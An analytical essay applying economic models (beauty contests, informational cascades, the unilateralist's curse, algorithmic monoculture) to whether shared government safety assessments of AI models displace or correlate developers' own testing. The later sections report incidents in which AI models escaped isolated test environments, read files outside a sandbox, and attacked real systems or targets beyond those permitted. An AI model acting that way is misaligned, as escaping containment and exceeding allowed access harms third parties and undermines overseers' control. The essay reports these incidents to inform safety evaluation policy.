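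An unpublished 2012 experiment by Dale and Morgan had already found that people put too much weight on an inaccurate public signal. According to Baeriswyl and Cornand, Dale and Morgan attributed this to people's dislike of choosing at or near the ends of a scale, which would pull every weight towards the middle. Baeriswyl and Cornand doubt this explanation, since their own participants often chose the extremes. Dale and Morgan didn't ask participants to estimate the truth, so their experiment can't distinguish misjudging the signals' precision from wanting to match other people's choices.

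Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira (2021), in *Public information and the concern for coordination*, found the same misjudgement among 252 participants in Strasbourg, but only when the signals were very unequal. When the private signal was twice as precise as the public one, people gave the public signal a weight of 0.36 in their estimates, close to the correct 0.33. When it was eight times as precise, they gave the public signal a weight of 0.30 instead of the correct 0.11. If everyone used a weight of 0.30, their estimates would be about 20% worse than if they had never seen the public signal.

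These participants also chose their own r. In theory they should have picked 1, because it is easier to match people who follow a public signal than to guess an unknown truth. On average they chose between 0.53 and 0.65 in most versions with a public signal, and only 0.31 when the private signal was eight times as precise. AI developers who write competitor clauses are also partly choosing how much to depend on others, so their motive to coordinate may change with the quality of the evidence.

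### From students to AI developers

Like the AI case, the experiments had only a few players (two or six), whereas the theory assumes infinitely many. Most of the differences between the experiments and the AI case matter, and they don't all affect the comparison in the same direction.

Developers probably think further ahead than students do, because they employ people to predict what rivals will do and have weeks to decide. In the model, deeper reasoning means more weight on the public signal. The students also had very little reason to improve. At r = 1/2, the best response to the other players was to give the shared hint a weight of 0.64. A player who gave it the average weight of 0.56 lost less than one point per round out of about 170, which was worth about a fifth of a cent at the exchange rate in those sessions. So for a given r and signals of known precision, I would not treat the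 students' mild overweighting as an upper limit for developers.

 Their figures are more likely to understate the effect.

High stakes might instead reduce reliance on a public signal when the signal is poor. In a different game, *Public Statistics and Private Experience* gave players public statistics about their opponents' past behaviour. Players used the statistics even when these were less precise than their own experience, except when the stakes were very high. When the statistics were more precise, players used them at very high stakes too. A developer with billions at stake may likewise ignore a crude government test that a student in an experiment would have weighted equally with their own information.

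Experts should also be better than students at judging how good a test is, but they would have less information to go on. The experimenters told the students exactly how large each error could be and revealed the truth after every round. No one can tell a developer the variance of a government score, especially when the benchmark is classified, and the true danger of a model may never become known. Developers could trust such a score too much because of its official source, or too little because they are proud of their own tests. The experiments can't show which, since a private hint on a screen is very different from months of a company's own work.

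A release is also a yes-or-no decision, so even mild overweighting can matter. In the five-developer example with r = 3/4, level-2 developers would give the government's score a weight of 0.83 instead of the justified two-thirds. After a score of 50, that is still enough to make Developers D and E release. In an earlier experiment on currency crises, where traders choose whether to attack, Cornand found that a public signal served as a focal point for people who also had private signals. The public signal made crises rarer and easier to predict, so a strong response to it isn't always bad for the authority that sends it.

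Professionals would be better test subjects than students, and researchers can recruit them. In *How is Information (Under-) Valued?*, Hoffman had internet businesspeople guess the prices of real domain names and buy information to improve their guesses. A similar experiment for AI would give safety staff from several companies the same mock government score but different internal results, and pay them partly for matching each other.

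The beauty contest with public and private signals seems not to have been tried on AI models. The nearest recent work, *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), had language models play games that rewarded them for giving the same answer or for giving different ones. Most models did better at both when told that the other player was a copy of themselves, so they can evidently take some account of who they are playing with. We don't know whether they would also overweight a shared signal, but it would matter if developers let similar models interpret their test results.

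## Does a shared assessment leave developers' own evidence unused or ungathered?

In theory, a shared assessment can leave developers' own evidence both unused and ungathered, even if no developer cares what the others do. Experiments with students support parts of this theory. But the little AI companies have published about their testing gives no sign that they test less because governments test too.

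### A verdict that outweighs every single test

Suppose five developers have similar models, which are equally likely to be all safe to release or all dangerous. A government laboratory announces one verdict, "safe" or "dangerous", and is right 80% of the time. Each developer also has its own test, which is right 70% of the time, and all the errors are independent. Releasing a dangerous model is as bad as withholding a safe one. The coordination motive r is zero, so each developer only wants to decide correctly about its own model.

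A developer whose test contradicts the verdict should still follow the verdict. The verdict is evidence for one answer at odds of 4 to 1 (80 to 20), and the test is evidence for the other at about 2.3 to 1 (70 to 30), so the verdict still has a 63% chance of being right. The developer also follows the verdict when the test agrees with it, so the test never changes the decision.

| Rule | How often the decision is right |
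| --- | --- |
| Each developer follows its own test | 70% |
| Each developer follows the verdict | 80% |
| All follow the majority of the five tests | 83.7% |
| All follow the verdict unless at least four tests contradict it | 88.1% |

Every developer gains from the verdict, but the five tests together contain more evidence than the verdict does, and none of that evidence affects the developers' decisions. The best rule is to overturn the verdict when at least four of the five tests contradict it. If exactly four do, one of them cancels out the test that agrees with the verdict, and the other three are evidence against the verdict at odds of almost 13 to 1. If only three do, the evidence left after cancelling is worth a single test, which is too little to overturn the verdict. No developer can apply this rule, because each sees only its own result.

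In Morris and Shin's model, private evidence doesn't go unused like this when r is zero, because actors choose a number and even weak evidence changes it a little. A yes-or-no decision changes only if the evidence is strong enough to reverse it.

Real tests give scores, though, and an extreme score can outweigh a verdict. Suppose half of a developer's test results are clear and right 90% of the time, while the other half are unclear and right only 50% of the time. The test is still right 70% of the time overall. The developer should now trust a clear result over the verdict and follow the verdict when its own result is unclear. The developer will then be right 85% of the time.

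Moderate caution also preserves the evidence that matters most for safety, which is a warning that contradicts a favourable verdict. A developer that fears a dangerous release more than a needless delay might want to be 70% sure that its model is safe before releasing it. After a favourable verdict, the chance that the model is safe is 90% if the developer's own test agrees and 63% if it doesn't, so a bad test result stops the release. A developer that releases as soon as safety looks more likely than not would release the model despite that result. After an unfavourable verdict, even a good test result raises the chance of safety only to 37%, so the cautious developer doesn't release the model, whatever its test shows.

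### Releasing one after another

Developers rarely release at the same moment, so they can learn from each other's decisions. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) shows that this can be enough to make people ignore good evidence. In its example, 100 people choose in turn between two restaurants, and general reputation slightly favours restaurant A. Ninety-nine have private tips that B is better, but the one with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's tip for B cancels out the first person's tip, so they follow reputation and go to A too. They would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from their choice and is in the same position they were. The same is true of everyone after that, so all 100 go to A.

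*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the usual term, "informational cascade", for a situation in which people do best to follow those who acted before them, regardless of their own information.

Their basic model can be applied to five developers, each with a test that is right 70% of the time, and no government verdict. The developers see earlier decisions but not the tests behind them. The first developer follows its test, so the others can infer the result. If the second developer's test contradicts the first's, the evidence is balanced and the second developer tosses a coin. If the first two decide alike, the third copies them even against its own test, and so does everyone after it, which is called a cascade. By the paper's formulas, the third developer is in a cascade 79% of the time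 and the fifth 96% of the time. The fifth is right 75% of the time, against 83.7% if it could see all five tests. In a long line of developers, about a quarter of cascades would settle on the wrong answer.

Each developer makes the best decision it can, but a developer that copies the others gives later developers no new evidence. Banerjee calls this harm to those who choose later the herd externality. It can be so large that people who don't yet know the order in which they will choose would all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

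A government verdict issued before developers decide can start a cascade immediately. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch prove that if the best-informed person decides first, everyone else follows. They also show that people who decide later can be better off when the first person is slightly less well informed. The table applies their reasoning to developers who decide after a verdict and whose own tests are 70% accurate.

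| Verdict | First developer is right | Second developer is right | Fifth developer is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| Right 69% of the time | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Right 71% of the time | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Right 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the shared verdict is right 71% of the time, every developer follows it, whatever its own test shows. If the verdict is right 69% of the time, the first developer follows its own test instead, so the second has two pieces of evidence to add to its own. For the fifth developer, the 69% verdict is about as good as one that is right 80% of the time.

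The timing of public information also matters. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that noisy public information can leave some people worse off if it comes before the first decision. Once a cascade has begun, public information benefits everyone, because the decisions of people in the cascade were already revealing nothing about their own evidence. Even a public signal weaker than one person's private signal can break a cascade, however many people have joined, since the cascade rests on the evidence of the first few. In one of their examples, 1,000 people decide in turn, each with a private signal that is right 75% of the time. They settle on the right answer 81% of the time without public information, 86% with an average of one public signal along the way and 98% with an average of ten.

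Cascades and the coordination motive can both make developers act alike. In the beauty contest, actors want to match each other, so they give the public signal more weight than it deserves as evidence, whereas in a cascade each person weighs the evidence correctly but the group still fails to use most of it. A cascade also stays fragile as it grows, while conformity becomes harder to break as more people join if they gain by matching each other. Letting developers see all their rivals' test results would remove the cause of a cascade, but not a developer's desire to match the others.

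Cascades also occur outside mathematical models. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that patients refuse good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue turned them down. It also cites experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' incorrect choices instead of their own signals.

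AI developers are probably less prone to cascades than the actors in the cascade model. They publish some of their safety results when they release an AI model, so rivals see part of the evidence as well as the decision. A developer also learns little from a rival's release about how well its own safeguards work. A cascade is most plausible for dangers that similar AI models share, and for tests that companies keep secret.

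### Why pay for a test that won't change the decision?

The analysis so far has assumed that developers' tests are free. If they aren't, a developer in the 80/70 example that expects to follow the verdict whatever its own test shows has no reason to pay for that test. Without a verdict, one test raises its chance of being right from 50% to 70%. With the verdict, one test adds nothing, and two independent tests raise the chance only from 80% to 82.6%. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues likewise notes that cascades become more likely when people have to pay for private signals.

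When actors choose a number, the incentive to test shrinks gradually instead of vanishing. Ui adds a stage to Morris and Shin's model in which each actor first buys private precision β. When everyone has the same β, the benefit of a little more is

(1 − r)²/(α + (1 − r)β)²

Developers gather less evidence of their own as the public precision α rises, because an actor that already has good public evidence gains less from adding to it. Economists call this crowding out. The motive to coordinate strengthens the effect. Christian Hellwig and Laura Veldkamp showed in 2009 that people who want to do what others do also want to know what others know, and a private test gives a developer no information that its rivals know for certain.

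If each unit of private precision costs the same amount c, actors buy

β = 1/√c − α/(1 − r)

or nothing, if this is negative. With c = 1 and r = 0, each unit of public precision displaces exactly one private unit. Until the public signal has driven out all private testing, total precision stays the same. The government's tests save the developers money but make nobody's estimate better.

With r = 3/4, each unit of public precision displaces four units of private precision. The table shows the effect on the average squared miss. The last column is the average payoff minus the cost of testing.

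| Public precision (α) | Private precision bought (β) | Miss if β had stayed at 1 | Actual miss | Payoff after testing costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.25 |
| 1/8 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.5 | −1.13 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 1.25 | 4 | −1.00 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.33 | −0.33 |

Crowding out makes the public signal much more likely to reduce accuracy. A signal with a precision of 3/4 would improve estimates if developers kept testing, but it makes them worse because developers stop. Yet the payoff in the last column rises throughout, because the savings on tests outweigh the larger errors. Luca Colombo and Gianluca Femminis proved in 2008 that this always happens when the cost is linear and private precision costs more than public precision.

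That result is not very reassuring for AI, because the model leaves out the damage to people other than the developer. The developer keeps the savings from testing less, while others bear much of the damage from a dangerous release. In the row where α is 1/4, society ends up worse off if a miss does outsiders more than a third as much damage as it does the developer.

If the cost rises faster than precision, better public information can lower welfare despite the savings. In Ui's model, this can happen when r is above 3/4 if the cost rises with the square of precision, or above 2/3 if it rises with the cube. As costs become steeper still, the threshold approaches 1/2, the threshold in Morris and Shin's original model.

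When the cost of precision rises steeply, a public signal crowds out less of developers' own testing, so they save less. Suppose r is 0.9, a precision of β costs β²/2, and developers buy a precision of 1 when there is no public signal. A public signal with a precision of 0.044 leads them to cut this to 0.73. If the cost were linear, with the same marginal cost at a precision of 1, they would cut it to 0.56. Developers therefore keep more of their own evidence in the quadratic case, but the public signal still lowers their payoff after testing costs from −0.60 to −0.64.

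Colombo, Femminis and Pavan studied a wider family of games in 2014. According to Ui, they found a condition under which public information that would help if the precision of people's private information were fixed also helps when people choose that precision. The beauty contest meets this condition. But their measure, too, counts the money people save by gathering less information.

For AI developers, the cost of testing probably rises steeply. Repeating an automated test costs about as much as the first run but reduces only the errors due to chance. To find dangers that existing tests miss, a company needs scarce specialists and time before release. If so, a government verdict would displace less private testing than the linear formula suggests, and would save developers less.

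### What people choose to look at

*Double overreaction in beauty-contests with information acquisition* (Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand, 2019) reports an experiment in which 144 people, mainly students in Strasbourg, divided a fixed amount of attention between two sources of information about an unknown number. One source contained an error common to everyone, and people who gave it their full attention all got the same reading. The other contained only errors specific to each person. The more attention a person gave to either source, the more precise their reading of it was.

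When only the truth counted, participants gave the common source 33% of their attention, although they should have given it none. When they also earned money by matching each other (r = 0.85), they gave it 76%, although they should have given it all of their attention. They also gave it more weight in their choices when matching paid, 0.64 compared with 0.37. Baeriswyl and colleagues call this a double overreaction, because the wish to match others affects both what people study and how they use it.

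By their formulas, moving all attention to the common source raises the lowest possible average squared miss from 0.75 to 1, and the equilibrium weights raise the miss further, to 1.55. The participants' average choices give a miss of about 0.89 without the matching incentive and 1.14 with it, an effect in the same direction as the theory predicts but weaker. Habits also mattered, as people who had first played without the matching incentive later gave less attention to the common source.

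Another experiment found a stronger effect than theory predicts. Banerjee, Qu and Zhao (2018), in *Clarity Trumps Content*, sold players signals from two sources that cost the same and were equally precise about the truth. The first source's error was mostly common to both players, and the second's was mostly specific to each player. When signals were cheap, players with a strong incentive to match each other should in theory have bought both, but they ignored the second source.

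When players had both signals, they gave too much weight to the one with mostly private errors, which drove their choices apart and lowered their earnings. Players who didn't buy that signal avoided this mistake. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that people's shallow reasoning doesn't make public signals safe once they choose what to learn. Cornand and Heinemann's more reassuring results came from experiments in which players received every signal for free.

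*Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* (Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a free public signal makes people buy less evidence, which neither of the other experiments did. Its 156 participants, students in Guatemala and the United States, guessed whether a jar was red or blue from draws of its 100 balls, 60 of which had the jar's colour. They worked alone and had no reason to match anyone else's guess. Everyone saw four free draws before guessing and could buy up to five more, but some of the free draws came only after the decision to buy.

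When the draws so far favoured one colour, the promise of more free draws made people buy more. In two of the situations tested, one colour was ahead by two draws. Participants who had seen three draws of one colour and one of the other, with no more free draws to come, bought at least one extra draw 34.5% of the time. Those who had seen two draws of the same colour, with two more free draws to come, did so 53.5% of the time. Among the 84 people who played every version, the promise raised the figure from 31.3% to 40.8%. When the draws so far were evenly balanced, the promise made people buy less.

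The reason is that a small amount of evidence is worthless if it can't change a decision, but it may be able to change one when combined with later evidence. The 80/70 example shows this too. Without a verdict, a second 70% test adds nothing, because if it disagrees with the first, the result is only a tie. If an 80% verdict will follow, two tests that agree can overrule it, so the second test raises the chance of a right decision from 80% to 82.6%. The verdict therefore removes the reason to buy just one test, but gives a developer that already has one test a reason to buy another.

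But Aycinena and colleagues found that when the evidence leaned one way, people who bought more because of the promise did not guess correctly more often. The experiment is evidence that free information doesn't always displace private effort, but it doesn't show that the extra effort makes decisions safer.

### Have AI developers cut their own tests?

The recent safety reports of the two leading developers describe a lot of in-house testing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said the company went through the standard testing process with the government for GPT-6 Astra. For the same model, OpenAI also describes a new alignment evaluation that can block even internal use, and internal and external attempts to get past its safeguards.

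Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes the company's own evaluations before release. Its later report on Mythos 5.1 also shows what an outside tester can add to Anthropic's own monitoring. An external partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its isolated test environment and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

In one collaboration, Anthropic's evidence improved the government's tests. The company gave American and British government testers details of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and direct access to the scores of its classifiers, the programs that detect harmful content. The testers could then target likely weak points. In the economists' models, the precision of public information (α) doesn't depend on the precision of private information (β). If the precision of a government's assessment does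 depend on what developers already know, a company that cut its own testing would also make the shared assessment worse.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a developer leaving much of the assessment to a government. Because nuclear information is so sensitive, Anthropic asked the US National Nuclear Security Administration to assess its models, and the two later jointly built a classifier for nuclear content. The government's work seems to have filled a gap more than it crowded out Anthropic's own, since the company could never have done the whole assessment itself.

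Developers are also seeking more outside evidence. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with independent evaluators, although there are doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence.

These reports don't show how much the companies would have tested without a government verdict, so they can't rule out that the verdict crowded out some of the companies' own testing. Models became far more dangerous in 2026, and OpenAI had a serious security incident in July, so testing should have grown a great deal anyway. A government verdict could have slowed that growth without causing a visible cut in testing.

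However, developers have good reasons to keep testing. In the models, a test only informs one decision, but companies also test to find and fix faults. Engineers can't learn from a verdict of "dangerous" which safeguard failed. Customers also want reliable products, and some tests that reveal commercial faults reveal dangerous ones too.

Many risks also arise before a government verdict exists. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although risks also depend on how developers use and govern models internally. A developer that relied on a government verdict would have no evidence about its model during the months when its staff were already using it.

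The law also gives developers reason to keep gathering their own evidence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the way California applies the law to have consequences well beyond the state. If sued, a company that had dropped a test its rivals still ran would also find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care, even with a favourable government assessment.

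These reasons don't apply equally to every test. A company needs to know whether its model follows instructions or leaks customers' data, whatever the government says. It has much less commercial use for an expensive laboratory study of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon. If government verdicts crowd out private testing, they will probably displace studies like this first, because such studies mainly inform a release decision that the verdict may already have settled.

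## Is it worse when all developers make the same mistake?

A shared mistake is worse than separate ones if the damage grows faster than the number of releases, but better if a single release can do all the damage. The comparison also depends on how independent the developers' own tests are, and AI tests seem to make many of the same errors.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

In 1859 Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia so that he could hunt them. Many others could have done the same and hadn't, but one person was enough, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a general problem. When any member of a group can act alone, the group acts as soon as its most optimistic member thinks it should. Even if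 the members' estimates of the action's value are accurate on average, the highest estimate tends to be too high, and more so in larger groups.

The curse doesn't require anyone to be selfish or biased. In the model, all agents want what is best for everyone, and their errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. If each of N agents has a probability p of wrongly approving something harmful, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

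1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose five developers have models of the same dangerous type, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe and releasing it. If their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one developer releases its model and a 0.001% chance that all five do. If they all follow one assessment that has the same 10% chance of missing the danger, both probabilities are 10%.

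Bostrom and colleagues discuss several remedies. Each agent can allow for the possibility that it is the most optimistic in the group and demand stronger evidence before acting. To bring the 41% down to 10% this way, each developer would have to cut its own miss rate to about 2.1%. The group can also let one member, such as the tallest, decide for everyone. This removes the group's bias towards acting, but nobody corrects that member's mistakes. A government verdict that every developer follows has the same strength and weakness. A majority vote would do much better, because at least three of five independent tests would miss the danger only 0.9% of the time.

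Bostrom and colleagues admit that more conformity might not have improved history, since people who defied the majority brought about much of what we now call progress. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies often discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful counterweight. AI developers have a commercial reason to release their systems, so there is probably less excessive caution in their industry for the curse to offset.

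### How the damage grows with each release

The next table gives the average damage from the dangerous models under four assumptions. The last column shows how often a common assessment would have to miss the danger to lead to more damage than five independent tests.

| How damage depends on releases | Independent errors | One shared error | Break-even miss rate of a common assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
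| The first release does 1 unit, later ones add nothing | 0.41 | 0.10 | 41% |
| Every release does 1 unit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |
| Damage is the square of the number of releases | 0.70 | 2.50 | 2.8% |
| 1 unit, but only if at least three developers release | 0.009 | 0.10 | 0.9% |

The average number of releases is 0.5 whether the developers' errors are independent or shared. With independent errors, a developer that releases usually does so alone, whereas with a shared error either all five release or none do. If damage grows with the square of the number of simultaneous releases, five releases together do 25 units of damage, while five separate releases do 5 in total.

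The most realistic row probably depends on the danger. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that provides it, so the first row seems closest. Faults that harm only a developer's own customers fit the second row. The last two rows describe dangers that strain the same defenders. For example, security teams might be able to repair the weaknesses that one new hacking model finds, but not those that five find in the same week.

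These are extreme cases, because developers who see a government score normally give some weight to their own tests too. The five-developer example, with its true danger of 60 and release threshold of 55, can illustrate the cases in between. The figures are averages over all the scores the tests might produce.

| Weight on the government's score | At least one releases | All five release | Average number of releases | Average squared number |
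| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 78% | 0.1% | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 2/3 (justified by the evidence) | 31% | 2.3% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 9/10 | 20% | 12% | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 0.9 | 4.5 |

If one release does as much damage as several, overweighting makes the world safer by lowering the chance of any release from 31% to 20%. If damage grows with the square of the number of releases, overweighting raises average damage from 1.9 to 3.5, which is more than the 2.6 the developers would cause without any government score. In Morris and Shin's basic model, a score twice as precise as each developer's own can never do net harm. This example shows that such a score can do net harm when releases do more damage together than separately.

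### Holding back a safe model

Mistaken caution, by contrast, is worse when developers share it. Suppose the five models are safe, each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly holding its own back, and the public gets the full benefit as soon as one developer releases. The benefit is then lost only if all five developers are too cautious, as Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) pointed out in an earlier version of *The Unilateralist’s Curse*. This happens 0.001% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they all make the same error.

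If the public loses the same amount for each model held back, shared and independent errors are again equally bad, because both hold back 0.5 models on average. If the loss grows with the square of the number held back, the average loss is again 0.7 for independent errors and 2.5 for a shared one.

Some benefits require everyone to take part. For example, a joint system for reporting attacks might be of little use unless all five developers join. A single developer that wrongly thinks the system is unsafe can then deprive the others of its benefits by refusing to join. This would happen 41% of the time if the developers' errors were independent, and 10% of the time if their errors were shared. Bostrom and colleagues count these cases as part of the unilateralist's curse, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

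When a single release decides the outcome, a common assessment therefore prevents many dangerous releases but sometimes denies everyone a useful model. If the models are equally likely to be safe or dangerous, this is worthwhile if a dangerous release does at least a third as much harm as a safe one does good. For a danger serious enough to need government testing, the harm should easily be that large.

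### When the average decision matters

For some dangers, what counts is the average of the developers' decisions, such as how strongly the industry as a whole protects its models. In Morris and Shin's set-up, averaging over n developers shrinks the variance of the private errors to one nth, but leaves the shared public error as large as before. If each developer gives its private signal a weight of w, the error in the average decision has a variance of

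w²/(nβ) + (1 − w)²/α

This is smallest when w = nβ/(α + nβ). With five developers and equally precise signals (α = β), the best weight on the private signal is 5/6, compared with 1/2 for a lone forecaster.

In the running example, where the government's score is twice as precise as a private signal, the variance of the average error is lowest when each developer gives its private signal 5/7 of the weight instead of one-third. This would reduce that variance from 14.7 to 8.6, but it would also raise each developer's own average squared miss from 20 to 33, so no developer would choose this weight out of self-interest. Developers can thus rely on a government score more than is good for the group even if they don't overweight it as evidence and don't care about matching each other. The socially optimal degree of coordination, r*, is −4 here.

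### A more accurate tool can make a group do worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies what happens when competitors all rely on one algorithm, which is called algorithmic monoculture by analogy with farms that grow a single crop. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The paper proves that, under two conditions on the rankings, there can be an algorithm that each firm prefers to use whatever the other does, even though both firms would do better if neither used it.

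Suppose, for example, that only one of three candidates is any good. A firm's own ranking puts that candidate first 50% of the time and is otherwise random. The algorithm's ranking puts the good candidate first 65% of the time and is otherwise random too.

| Ranking used | Firm 1 gets the good candidate | Firm 2 gets the good candidate | One of them does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both use their own | 46% | 46% | 92% |
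| Only Firm 1 uses the algorithm | 52% | 42% | 94% |
| Both use the algorithm | 44% | 44% | 88% |

If the algorithm misses the good candidate, a second firm using the same list is less likely to correct the mistake than a firm with its own list. This harm can arise even when neither firm wants to match the other and no sudden change in conditions makes the algorithm fail.

The harm may be small, though. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on how much overall welfare such a hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. Hiring also differs from releasing AI models, since two firms can't hire the same person but five developers can all release. The search for dangerous flaws is more like hiring. If two safety teams choose what to investigate from the same official list of priorities, both are likely to neglect a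 danger that the list wrongly ranks near the bottom.

### Do AI tests share their errors?

No study appears to have measured how strongly errors in different developers' safety tests are correlated. Indirect evidence comes from language models, which testers often use to grade other models' answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to share more errors. So did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

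Shared mistakes also affect grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model to judge others, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if each firm had picked interviewees at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so some of the shared rejections were correct.

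*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that leading models from different companies also share errors. When they judged which of two answers was better, their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as between different versions of Google's Gemini (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a weaker one with openly available weights was only 0.07. As a second judge, a weaker model can therefore add more independent evidence than another leading model, though its verdicts may be less accurate.

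A correlation of 0.42 would make a large difference to the five developers with 10% miss rates. Suppose their tests all succeed or fail together 42% of the time and are independent the rest of the time.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.42 | One shared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one releases | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| All five release | 0.001% | 4.2% | 10% |
| Damage if it grows with the square | 0.70 | 1.46 | 2.50 |
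| A majority of tests miss the danger | 0.9% | 4.7% | 10% |

If developers' tests are like this, their errors are already partly correlated, so a common assessment removes less diversity than the comparison with independent errors suggests. For the same reason, a majority vote among developers would protect the public less well than it would if their errors were independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates how shared mistakes can weaken a majority vote. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models was right. Bostrom and colleagues note in their 2013 version that majority voting can tolerate some correlation, but here the models' errors were evidently too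 correlated for the vote to beat the best model.

The correlation between different models' errors varies widely between studies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 for forecasting errors by Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o (now an old model), against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecast wrong in the same direction, so a high correlation isn't entirely due to flaws in the models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors, but an average of 0.90 among a group of other models. Some pairs of models are apparently much more useful than others as checks on each other.

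Different kinds of software can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated grader and found that both made errors in the same places. These errors may come from the graders' training, but they may also come from unclear grading standards or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct grades. Replacing the grader won't fix errors caused by the grading standard.

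Exam questions and grading are very different from judging whether a model can break into a power station. Human experts also take part in safety testing, and their errors may be less alike. But developers and governments share some test material. Anthropic included the hacking benchmark ExploitBench in its safety report on Mythos 5, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OpenAI used it for Astra, and the British and American government testers used it for Kimi K3. A gap in ExploitBench could therefore mislead all of them unless their other tests cover it.

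### Four developers and one contractor

Developers also share contractors. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real computer systems during hacking tests, and the same company, Irregular, had built the test environment in all four cases.

The models had to break into a simulated network and find hidden information. A mistake in the set-up gave them internet access they were not supposed to have. In one scenario, the name of the fictional target company happened to match a real website, and some models attacked the real one. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the same underlying issue as the cause of the incidents its customers had disclosed. After it was published, Google confirmed three further incidents in September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to an Irregular spokesperson,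 these involved the same security issues.

Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, but Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. All three involved the unintended internet connection, but only one involved the matching name.

At least two other incidents that summer had separate causes. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by exploiting an unknown flaw to escape from an isolated environment. In late July, models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the permitted targets in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the models internet access but hadn't explicitly told them how they could use it, an omission the institute considers a possible cause. This case shows that a government tester can also expose several developers to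 one weakness in its set-up.

This doesn't prove that the developers misjudged how dangerous their models were. Anthropic found the problem in only six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, too few to change a model's score noticeably. But a more basic flaw in Irregular's scenarios, such as a target that was much too hard to reach, could have lowered the scores of all four developers' models. Each developer might then have taken the others' low scores as independent confirmation of its own.

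The public was in a similar position. The four companies announced the incidents separately over seven weeks (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*), so one supplier's problem looked like a series of unrelated breakouts. Anyone who counted them as four independent pieces of evidence about how hard AI models are to control would have drawn too strong a conclusion.

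One advantage of a shared flaw is that a single discovery can be enough to fix it for everyone. Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and found all three of its incidents by the next day. It told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. Google's incidents dated from May, and Irregular says it notified all the affected developers in late July. If each developer had used a different contractor, four flaws might have required four separate searches.

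This advantage depends on the contractor passing the news on. In August, Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether the problem had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

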